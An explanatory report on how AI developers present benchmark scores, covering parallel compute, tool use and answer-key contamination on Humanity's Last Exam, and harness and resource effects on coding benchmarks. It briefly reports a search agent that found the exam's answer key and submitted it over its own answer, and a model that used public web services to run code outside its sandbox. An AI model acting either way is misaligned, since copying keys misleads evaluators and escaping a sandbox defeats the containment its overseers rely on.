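Another objection, which applied to both companies, was that a single attempt at high effort can use a great deal of computation. One commenter whom LatestLY quotes made this point by putting the "1" in o3-mini's pass@1 in mocking quotation marks. Anthropic uses the term serial compute for making one chain of reasoning longer, and parallel compute for producing many chains. Allowing each model one attempt equalizes only the number of answers. One model may still write five times as much as another before it answers, or cost five times as much per word. Equal attempts are still the better default for a launch chart,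 because a user normally asks a question once.

### From charts to products

Five days after xAI's post, Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reported 84.8% on GPQA for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, just above xAI's 84.6% for Grok 3. Anthropic used the compute equivalent of 256 separate answers and had a second model, trained to score answers, pick which one to submit. A scoring model can choose a good answer that only a few of the chains reached, which a majority vote cannot do, and Anthropic found that scores kept rising with this method after the gains from voting had levelled off. It plotted the results of voting, the scoring model and pass@k together. It also stated that the deployed model did not offer parallel compute, so customers could not use the system that scored 84.8%.

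Claude 3.7 Sonnet trailed Grok 3 on AIME 2024, even with parallel compute. R&D World lists a lower and a higher score for each model, so readers can compare the models on both. Claude scored 61.3% and 80.0%, and Grok 3 scored 83.9% and 93.3%.

The same practice had more effect on the Claude 4 launch in May 2025, when Anthropic called Claude Opus 4 the world's best coding model. Beebom's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Set a New Benchmark* gives Opus 4 a score of 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, against 72.1% for OpenAI's Codex-1, a lead too small to mean anything. With parallel compute, Opus 4 scored 79.4%, more than seven points above Codex-1's unassisted score. Anthropic explained in fine print, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, that an internal scoring model selected the best of several attempts. Lambert called the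 presentation arguably misleading because users had no access to that version. Anthropic did print the ordinary score first, which xAI's text had not done.

Meanwhile, developers had begun to sell models that use parallel compute. Lambert cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI's o1 pro, a more expensive version of o1, answers a question several times and returns the most common answer. Google's Deep Think mode for Gemini also pursues several lines of reasoning at once. xAI followed in July 2025 with Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents on the same question. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, Musk said that the agents settle on an answer by "comparing notes" and not by majority vote. The difference matters outside mathematics. A computer can count matching answers on AIME, where every answer is a whole number, but two good essays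 or working programs will almost never match word for word.

A score from many attempts fairly describes a product if the product makes all those attempts for every customer request, chooses among them without knowing the right answer, and returns one result. Grok 4 Heavy meets that condition. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, Scientific American reports 44.4% for Heavy and 38.6% for Grok 4 with tools. Charts should show the higher score under Heavy's name rather than as a taller bar for Grok 4. Claude 3.7's 84.8% doesn't meet the condition, though it was a legitimate research result. Grok 3's 93.3% doesn't appear to meet it either, judging by xAI's post. The company told users to press a "Think" button to get the model's reasoning, but didn't say in the post that pressing it would run 64 attempts.

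### What the extra attempts cost

Even a fair score for a product that runs several attempts in parallel can mislead a buyer who doesn't know its price. The most useful figure to report with the score is the average cost per task, including discarded attempts and any model used to choose the answer. Response time also matters, although running attempts in parallel may add little to it.

At OpenAI's direction, the organizers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, tested o3 with 6 samples per puzzle and with 1,024. It scored about 76% and 87%. Lambert thinks the answers were probably chosen by vote among the samples. The larger run used 172 times the compute and produced 5.7 billion tokens, the word fragments that developers charge for, on 100 puzzles. At the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI then charged for o1, the larger run would have cost about $3,400 per puzzle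 and the smaller one about $20. Each of the eleven additional puzzles that the larger run solved would have cost roughly $31,000. These are estimates, because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3. Lambert read a higher figure, about $5,000 per puzzle, from the published chart.

The organizers plotted cost on the horizontal axis of their chart, which is better than leaving it out. But Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that they never tested o1 and o3 at the same cost, so readers could not tell whether a difference in scores came from a better model or from more spending. The axis was also logarithmic, so each step multiplied the cost and a thousandfold difference looked modest.

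Some leaderboards list the total cost of each run. In *Aider Polyglot leaderboard* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison reproduced the top of one such leaderboard for coding, where o1 at high effort scored 61.7% for $186.50 and o3-mini at high effort scored 60.4% for $18.16. The o1 run cost about ten times as much for 1.3 more points. Neither model used majority voting, so costs should be reported beside single-attempt scores as well.

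### Averages over repeated trials

By April 2025, when OpenAI published *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, voting could add little to AIME scores. With a tool for running code, o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 with one attempt and 100% with a majority vote over eight attempts. OpenAI reported both scores and warned readers not to compare them with those of models without tools.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 reports scores averaged over five single-attempt trials at maximum effort. This takes as many answers as a majority vote over five, but the result is still a pass@1 score, with less random variation than a single trial would give. Fixing the number of trials in advance also prevents a developer from publishing only its best run.

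Testing a model at maximum effort still favours it, and reporting its best score from any effort level would again let developers choose results after seeing them. Averaging five runs of a developer's own model also doesn't make its score comparable with one published by a rival, unless the rival followed a similar procedure.

Large gaps like those that majority voting once produced now appear between standard models and higher-priced tiers with separate product names. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 52.1% and GPT-5.4 Pro at 58.7%, and GPT-5.5 at 52.2% and GPT-5.5 Pro at 57.2%, all with tools. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, at 54.7%, scores above the standard GPT-5.5 but below the Pro version. Giving each tier its own row fixes the fault in the Grok 3 chart, where the extra attempts looked like part of the ordinary model, but it doesn't show buyers how much more the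 Pro versions cost.

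## Tool access on Humanity's Last Exam

In January 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). They wanted a harder test than exams such as MMLU, on which leading models were already scoring above 90%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in Nature, describes how the organizers chose the questions. They offered $500,000 in prizes, and nearly 1,000 specialists contributed. A question went to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed to answer it correctly, and about 13,000 questions met that condition. The public exam has 2,500 questions, 41% of them in mathematics, and the organizers keep another set private. Most questions need a short exact answer, which a language model compares with the answer key.

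The organizers first reported scores for models working without tools. GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1 got 8.0%. They had asked for questions that a simple web search couldn't answer. To check this after the release, they gave some models search tools, looked at every question that a model got right only with search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. The remaining questions should therefore be hard to answer with a quick lookup, though not necessarily with longer research.

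### How scores with tools became the headline

Less than two weeks after HLE was released, OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* reported a score of 26.6% for deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports. The next-best model in OpenAI's table, o3-mini at high effort, scored 13.0%. A footnote explained that deep research had used browsing and the programming language Python. The other models had access to neither tool.

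The press mostly reported the score without the footnote's distinction. Fortune put it in a headline, *OpenAI’s deep research can complete 26% of Humanity’s Last Exam* (McKenna, 2025). TechRadar's *OpenAI's Deep Research smashes records for the world's hardest AI exam* reported a 183% improvement in under two weeks, which matches the increase over DeepSeek-R1's 9.4%, scored without tools. But Data Phoenix's *OpenAI recently joined the AI research assistant trend* called the comparison "somewhat unfair".

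OpenAI reasonably tested deep research with a browser, since customers always use it that way. But its table had no score for the same model without tools, so readers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the browser rather than the model.

Some later models have both scores. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the Grok 4 figures below, and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) gives the Claude figures.

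| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

Tools help less when a model already does well without them, probably because it knows or can work out more of what a search would find. Tools also narrow the gap between the models. Fable 5.1 leads Fable 5 by 3.1 points without tools and by 1.2 with them. On 2,500 questions, a difference between two scores at these levels must be at least about 2.7 points to be statistically significant, unless the tester compares the models question by question. A reader who saw only the scores with tools would therefore miss the clearer evidence that Fable 5.1 is better.

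### What search adds and what it can find

Without tools, a model has to answer from what it learned in training and what it can work out. With search, it can look up a rare fact, read the paper behind a question or check a guess. The score then depends on both what the model knows and how well it does research.

Search can raise HLE scores substantially. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues tested three agents from the search company Perplexity with and without search. Search roughly tripled the score of one of them, Sonar Deep Research. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) argues, by contrast, that retrieval plays a minor role in HLE because the questions often need expert reasoning that documents don't supply. Its experiment compared ways of choosing among several answers from one model. Choosing with the retrieved documents gave 32.5%, and a method based on the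 model's confidence gave 31.8%. This is weak evidence on whether search itself helps, so the Perplexity experiment is more informative, at least for models that score low without tools.

Models with search tools can also find the answer key. HLE's organizers restrict access to their dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, but other people have uploaded unrestricted copies. Perplexity's agents retrieved such copies for about 3.4% of HLE questions. In one case, Sonar Deep Research calculated an answer, found the key, and submitted the key's answer instead of its own. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 points. Because so few questions were affected, that drop lowers the score on the whole exam by only about half a point.

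The true effect may be larger, because the researchers' check caught only Hugging Face links with the benchmark's name in the address. In another test, they limited searches to pages from before HLE's release. Scores fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research, but stayed well above those without search. Newer pages, some of which copy or discuss the questions, therefore probably raised the scores, while much of the benefit of search was legitimate. The date filter could miss pages with no date information.

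Contamination also varies between developers. Han and colleagues tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI too, and these almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report a larger effect, of up to 4 points, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE, but the evidence is thin. Their main test subject, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on those where its searches returned no suspicious links. The 4 points appear to be the difference between these scores, which measures the effect only if both groups of questions are equally hard. With so few questions, the difference is also small enough to be due to chance. A suspicious link could be any page on Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub, and by the researchers' count, the agent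 found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions.

A model that copies the answer key can also outscore one that reasons well, because good reasoning can lead to answers that differ from the key. HLE's organizers estimate that experts disagree with the official answer to 15.4% of the public questions.

### Blocking the answer key

A developer can block pages before the model reads them, or check afterwards what it read. Anthropic did both for Fable 5.1. In the test with tools, the model could search the web, open pages, and write and run code, using up to one million tokens per question. Anthropic's blocklist has more than 70 entries, including Hugging Face and several of its mirrors, the exam's website, the Nature paper, web archives, code search engines, a translation service and individual posts on X. Claude Opus 5 then reviewed every transcript and flagged any in which the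 model seemed to have taken an answer from a page about HLE. Anthropic marked the answers in confirmed cases wrong.

Anthropic also restricted the model to opening web addresses that had already appeared in its conversation, such as those in search results. It added this rule after finding in internal tests that a model could use public web services to run its own code outside the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and to make arbitrary web requests.

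The system card includes the full blocklist, so other testers can block the same pages. Anthropic had already published a blocklist for Fable 5 in June, as a reader pointed out in a Hacker News discussion of that *System Card*. The entries for single blog posts suggest that Anthropic adds pages as it finds them, so a new copy of the answer key would stay available until someone noticed it.

In 2025, Han and colleagues recommended combining filters, audits and disclosure because each defence fails in some cases. For example, benchmark makers often put a unique marker in their data so that developers can exclude that data from training, but some people removed the marker before re-uploading HLE.

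Blocking all of Hugging Face also removes pages that could legitimately help, so a careful developer may score lower than a careless one. Readers can account for this only if both developers disclose their filtering rules.

### One row, different tools

OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has only one HLE row, labelled "w/ tools". It lists 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 65.0% for Fable 5.1, 63.8% for Fable 5 and 63.6% for Opus 5. The Claude scores are identical to those Anthropic published, so OpenAI evidently copied them. The Claude models therefore used Anthropic's tools, while GPT-6 Astra used OpenAI's. OpenAI doesn't explain in the footnotes which tools those were, whether it blocked any sites, or how it graded the answers.

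OpenAI thus gave no assurance that it had measured its rivals the same way. The mismatch probably doesn't change which model is ahead, because Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools, 3.7 points more than GPT-6 Astra scored with them. A model without search can't look up the answers, so a looser blocklist can't explain that lead. Differences in grading might explain it, since Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.6 to grade answers and HLE's organizers used OpenAI's o3-mini. Training data might also explain it, because HLE's questions had been public for well over a year by Fable 5.1's knowledge cutoff in June 2026.

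OpenAI left out scores without tools, even those Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Readers therefore can't tell how much the tools helped GPT-6 Astra. The row is also blank for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, so readers can't see how much progress OpenAI made.

Even so, OpenAI probably did not choose this setting to make itself look better, since it published a row in which it trails by almost eight points. Anthropic's choices are also reassuring, because restricting its model's browsing and marking leaked answers wrong tend to lower its score. The deep research launch is less reassuring, because only OpenAI's new product had tools and it ranked first.

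Safeguards can also make scores differ. Anthropic set Fable 5 to pass most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and those subjects make up 18% of HLE. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 53%, and the model refused 9% of the questions. If those refusals counted as wrong answers, Fable 5 got about 58% of the remaining questions right, consistent with Anthropic's score of 57.8% without tools.

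### How prompt wording affects comparisons with tools

Giving every model identical tools would not make a comparison fully reliable, because each model decides when to use them and the wording of the prompt can influence that decision. In October 2026, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, measured the effect on six open models, all far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They used questions about molecules, networks, written music, financial tables and mathematics, and worded the instructions in five ways. For each pair of models they calculated the spread

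S = max D(w) − min D(w)

where D(w) is the first model's accuracy minus the second's under wording w. If the first model leads by 8 points under one wording and trails by 4 under another, the spread is 12 points.

Tools typically increased a pair's spread by 12 points on molecules, 8 on tables, 6 on music, 4 on mathematics and 3 on networks, compared with reasoning without tools. With tools, some pairs also changed places, with each model leading by more than five points under at least one wording. This happened to 4 of the 15 pairs on molecules, 4 on music and 2 on mathematics, but to none when the models reasoned without tools.

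On molecules, the cause was mainly how often a model used its tools. Asked to count the heavy atoms in one molecule, Qwen3-8B called the counting tool under four wordings and was right each time. Under the fifth it counted by itself and got the answer wrong. A model's accuracy can be written as

accuracy = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀)

where c is the share of questions on which it calls a tool, a₁ is its accuracy on those questions and a₀ is its accuracy on the rest. Suppose a₁ is 98% and a₀ is 50%. The model scores 98% if it always calls a tool and about 79% if it does so on 60% of questions. A rival that scores a steady 90% would lose under the first wording and win under the second. When the researchers put the tool's output directly in the prompt, the median spread on molecules was only 2 points, compared with 17 when the models had to call the tool themselves.

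These results may overstate the problem for commercial models. Most tests required models to request tools in plain text. When three of the models used their own built-in format for calling tools, the researchers no longer detected any extra spread on molecules. Some remained on tables and mathematics, where a tool returns information that the model still has to combine. Searching the web for an HLE question is more like those tasks, but the study did not test HLE or web search. The practical effect was also modest, since picking the best model under one wording and then using it with the other wordings lowered accuracy on average by 3 points in music and by less than 1 point elsewhere.

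Modrzejewski and Radzikowski make four recommendations:

- On multiple-choice questions, compare the letter a model rates most probable at the start of its reply with the one it gives on a separate answer line.
- Repeat each comparison under several wordings, and report how often each model calls tools alongside the accuracy scores and the gaps between models.
- Run the test again with the tools' output already in the prompt, to separate failing to obtain information from failing to use it.
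- Report the tool interface, rejected or repeated calls, and runs that reached a limit.

Neither Anthropic's account of its HLE test nor OpenAI's launch page reports how often the models used their tools. Anthropic could add this with little extra work, since it already has Claude Opus 5 review every transcript.

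## Coding agents: SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench

On a coding benchmark, a model has to repair or build working software, not just produce a short answer as it does on an exam question with search tools. This can take more than a hundred steps, and the harness affects every one. Developers have competed mainly on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

SWE-bench dates from 2023 and has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or feature request. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before a person fixed it. The model's fix must then pass every test in a set that the model never sees. Some of these tests check that the fix works, and others check that it didn't break anything else.

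Terminal-Bench tests work on the command line, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a system. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off software environment), tests and a reference solution.

### One task, step by step

Anthropic published a typical SWE-bench run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took 12 steps. It went roughly like this:

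1. The harness inserts the issue into a prompt that suggests a general approach. The model also gets descriptions of two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files.
2. The model asks to see the project's folders. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation.
3. The model writes a short script to reproduce the fault and runs it to confirm that the fault occurs.
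4. The model edits the project's code and runs the script again.
5. The model submits its work, and the grader runs the hidden tests.

Small details of the tools can determine whether a run succeeds. Anthropic's editing tool replaces a passage only if the text the model quotes occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise it returns an error, and the model can try again. The tool accepts only full file paths, because models made mistakes with relative paths after moving to another folder.

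The conversation grows with every step, so many harnesses trim it. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a Princeton University harness that keeps the last five results in full and cuts each earlier one to a single line. If the model writes a malformed command, the harness prompts it again until it writes a valid one, then deletes all but the first error message.

Every harness also needs a stopping rule. Anthropic let the model work until it ended the run itself or exceeded its limit of 200,000 tokens. Some runs took more than 100 turns, so a tester with a limit of 50 would have recorded them as failures. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 per task and submitted whatever edits existed once that was spent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a limit of 2 million tokens, not counting text the model rereads, and a reminder of the remaining budget after each turn. Epoch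 AI also blocks network access and deletes the project's later history, where a model could look up the human fix.

### From SWE-agent to private harnesses

Yang and colleagues were the first to show clearly how much a harness could raise a model's score on SWE-bench. They ran the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, in several harnesses on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 easier tasks.

| Harness for GPT-4 Turbo | Tasks solved |
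|---|---|
| Relevant files pasted into one prompt | 2.7% |
| Plain Linux shell | 7.3% |
| Plain Linux shell, with a worked example | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent, without a worked example | 16.3% |
| SWE-agent, with a worked example | 18.0% |

SWE-agent solved 12.47% of tasks on the full SWE-bench, compared with a previous best of 3.8%. The paper's best-known figure is a gain of 10.7 points over the plain shell on SWE-bench Lite, but only SWE-agent had a worked example in that comparison. The gain is 7.0 points when both have the example and 9.0 when neither does. Even a 7.0-point gain is too large to be noise on Lite's 300 tasks.

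Adding a search tool to SWE-agent could lower its score. The agent scored 18.0% with its usual short summaries of search results, 15.7% with no search tools, and 12.0% with a tool that showed results one at a time. With that last tool, the model tended to look through every result, which used up its budget.

In August 2024, OpenAI released a cleaner version of SWE-bench. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these in the best of several public harnesses, compared with 16% on the original set. OpenAI wanted the benchmark partly for its Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model could cause severe harm. It warned that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness.

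Developers soon preferred their own harnesses. Anthropic reported 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ahead of the previous record of 45%, and described its prompt and two tools in detail. It ran all the Claude models in its chart in the same harness. Zhang and colleagues list Grok 4 at 58.6% in SWE-agent and at 72–75% in xAI's harness. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for R1-0528 in Agentless. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes Agentless as a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, got 33% for the same model with the setup Epoch AI used at the time. They found that some models often failed to call the tools at all, which ended the run.

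Some developers also left tasks out. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, because it had trouble running the rest. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 in later releases. A model that scores 75% on 477 tasks would score about 71.6% on all 500 if it failed the other 23, and about 76.2% if it solved them. The real effect was probably much smaller. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks and calculates that this would change GPT-5 mini's score by 0.1 points. Still, a lead of a point or less meant little when two developers had used different sets of tasks.

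Other scores came from several attempts at each task. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's system writes ten candidate fixes, each with its own test, and runs the tests to find the three fixes that pass most often. A model then picks one of the three. The system never sees the hidden tests. According to the software company Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5*, Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with one attempt and 82.0% with parallel compute. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* describes an agent in which Anthropic's model did the main work and OpenAI's o1 combined the results, so its score of 65.4% can't be credited to either model alone.

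Anthropic published both of its scores. But developers who tested a model in a private harness seldom also published its score in a public one, so readers usually could not compare the two.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons to distrust further gains.

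The first was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the issue never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the whole benchmark's tasks were invalid. OpenAI's audit implies at least 16%, or about 82 of the 500.

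OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, and all three sometimes reproduced the human fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not mention, and the model's reasoning shows that the parameter came from its training on a later version of the software.

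Later scores support OpenAI's argument. If the 82 flawed tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. By September 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by the independent testing company Vals AI, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have remembered the fixes or become good at guessing what a project's maintainers would want, but we can't tell which from the score.

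Dropping a benchmark can also spare a developer an unflattering comparison, but OpenAI had little reason to avoid one here. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex practically tied with Claude Opus 4.6, scoring 78.0% to Claude's 78.2%. OpenAI also published its evidence and recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The timing was more convenient for OpenAI this time. The best score the paper cites, 80.3%, matches the one Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, when R&D World listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. OpenAI's motives may have been mixed, but the flaws are real. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task, and OpenAI had to admit that its own advice had been wrong.

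Anthropic continued to report SWE-bench Verified scores, including 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. R&D World's table lists "NA" for GPT-5.5 on the benchmark. Vals AI, using a minimal public harness, matched Anthropic's scores for both Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (88.6%). Anthropic's numbers were therefore accurate, and its private setup gave it no visible advantage. It is unclear how well a 95% score measures programming ability. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because so many score near the top.

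### How much the harness changes a score

The largest measurements of harness effects come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Princeton. The team ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. On three benchmarks, they compared a harness built for the task with their own general-purpose one. On a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, the specialized harness, SWE-agent, scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons.

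Zhang and colleagues report how much some models' scores differed between the two harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the general-purpose harness. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in the general-purpose harness, and o4-mini's two scores were nearly 48 points apart.

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each scored 34 points lower with the weaker harness than with SWE-agent, so Sonnet led by 22 points with either one. A bad harness can make models look much weaker without changing the gap between them. But a chart that compared GPT-5's score with SWE-agent to Sonnet's score with the weaker harness would put GPT-5 ahead by 12 points.

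Harnesses don't always affect models so evenly. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI's in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how far rankings of the same models agree across harnesses, where 1 means full agreement. Agreement was 0.15 for that web benchmark and 0.85 for a benchmark on reproducing scientific papers. The uncertainty is wide, from 0.004 to 0.58 for the web benchmark, but the two ranges don't overlap.

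Epoch AI reports that changing the harness has a smaller effect on the full SWE-bench Verified, up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, but does not name the harnesses it compared. These differences are still well outside normal variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on the benchmark for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a score based on one run per task could move by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

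An apparent harness effect can also be a grading error. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard showed a gap between two harnesses on TAU-bench Airline, a simulated customer-service test. In November 2026, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* traced that gap to errors in the grader. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the errors and added warnings within five weeks. This is a reason to examine the transcripts before crediting a harness with a large gain, though it doesn't overturn the SWE-bench results.

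### Anthropic's experiment with memory limits

The computer running a benchmark can change the score, even with the same model and harness. Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard. Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Rentier Digital's *The AI Model You Chose Was Picked by a Server* explains that Anthropic's system stopped any run that exceeded this amount, even briefly, while the leaderboard's computing provider allowed short overruns.

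In February 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how resource limits affect coding benchmark scores. It ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings: 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 times the recommended amount, and no limit (gu-log, *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret*, 2026). Scores at the tightest and loosest settings differed by 6 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time (*Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*).

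The extra resources had different effects below and above three times the recommended amount. According to the case study by ZenML, a company that makes software for running AI systems, moving from the strict limit to the threefold limit mainly prevented spurious crashes. The share of runs that failed for technical reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because many of the crashed runs would have failed anyway.

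Above the threefold limit, the extra memory began to help the model solve tasks. Technical failures fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes cannot explain at least 2 points of the gain. With more memory, a model can install large software packages or run demanding tests that would otherwise be impossible. Both tight and loose limits are reasonable, but they test different things, because a tight limit favours models that write lean code and a loose one favours models that use heavy tools.

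Anthropic found the same pattern on SWE-bench, but the effect was smaller, with five times the memory adding only about 1.5 points. It proposed that benchmarks specify a guaranteed minimum and a separate, higher cutoff for each task, and advised readers to be sceptical of leads of less than 3 points when testers don't document their machines. Anthropic itself advertises small leads on such benchmarks.

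Terminal-Bench's maintainers later used Anthropic's method to set the resource limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. They allowed eight hours per task, and the leading models now rarely run out of time. Testers must now rerun their models when the first digit of the version number changes, but need only regrade old runs when the second digit changes.

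### Which harness developers use on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench comes with its own harness, Terminus 2, which sends keystrokes to a terminal and works with any model. Developers can instead use their commercial coding products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. Epoch AI therefore lists each score by both model and harness. Epoch AI says some of these products adjust reasoning effort in ways that testers can't observe or correct.

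Launch tables often name the model but not the harness. R&D World's table for June 2026 has one row for Terminal-Bench 2.1, with Fable 5 at 84.3%, GPT-5.5 at 83.4% and Opus 4.8 at 82.7%. Only GPT-5.5's entry names a harness, Codex CLI. Its score comes from OpenAI's launch material, and the other two come from Anthropic. On a test this size, gaps of about a point would be noise even if the harnesses had been identical. Safeguards also lowered Fable 5's score. Mythos 5, the same model without the filters that sometimes hand a task to Opus 4.8, scored 88.0%.

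Developers can also tune a harness to the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues cite one project that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% by letting software rewrite the harness. Another raised an unchanged model's score from 52.8% to 66.5% with better prompts and extra checks. If the tuning uses the same 89 tasks as the final test, part of such a gain may not carry over to other work. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) instead tunes on 36 tasks and tests on the other 53.

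That project started from GPT-5.5 in an unmodified Terminus 2, which solved 21 of the 36 tuning tasks, or 58.3%. The 25-point gap between this and the 83.4% in Codex CLI is not a reliable measure of how much OpenAI's harness helps, because a score on 36 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points and the benchmark had changed in between. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Fixing them for version 2.1 raised scores by up to 12 points, although the ranking of 19 agents stayed almost the same.

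### A common harness or each model's own

Some evaluators use a common harness so that the model is the main difference between two scores. Vals AI runs nearly every model in mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a shell. The SWE-bench website keeps a separate "Bash Only" ranking for the same purpose, because its main leaderboard mixes simple loops with systems that make many attempts. The Center for AI Safety chose Terminus 2 in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* to keep the comparison fair. A common harness also removes the temptation to adjust the setup for one model until its score goes up.

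Developers can reply that no harness is neutral. A shell-only test rewards fluency with shell commands, and Lambert's point that an unfamiliar harness understates a model's ability also applies here. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in the standard harness, so a developer could move from last place to first by switching to its own harness. Customers who use Claude Code would reasonably want to know the higher score.

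A model's own harness doesn't always give the higher score, though. Vals AI tested two models both ways on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model and harness | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 |
| GPT-5.5, mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 |

Both products scored lower but cost half as much or less. They may stop sooner or use less reasoning by default, which could suit a customer better than a few extra points. Opus 4.8 scores higher in both setups, by 6.0 points in the common harness and 9.4 when each model runs in its developer's product.

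A common harness is the better default for comparing models, as long as the tester checks that every model can operate it. Otherwise, a model may score low because it has trouble with the harness, as DeepSeek did when it scored 33% in Epoch AI's setup. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models and leading products for measuring what the best systems can do. Zhang and colleagues would also accept running every model in several harnesses, and they want testers to always disclose the harness.

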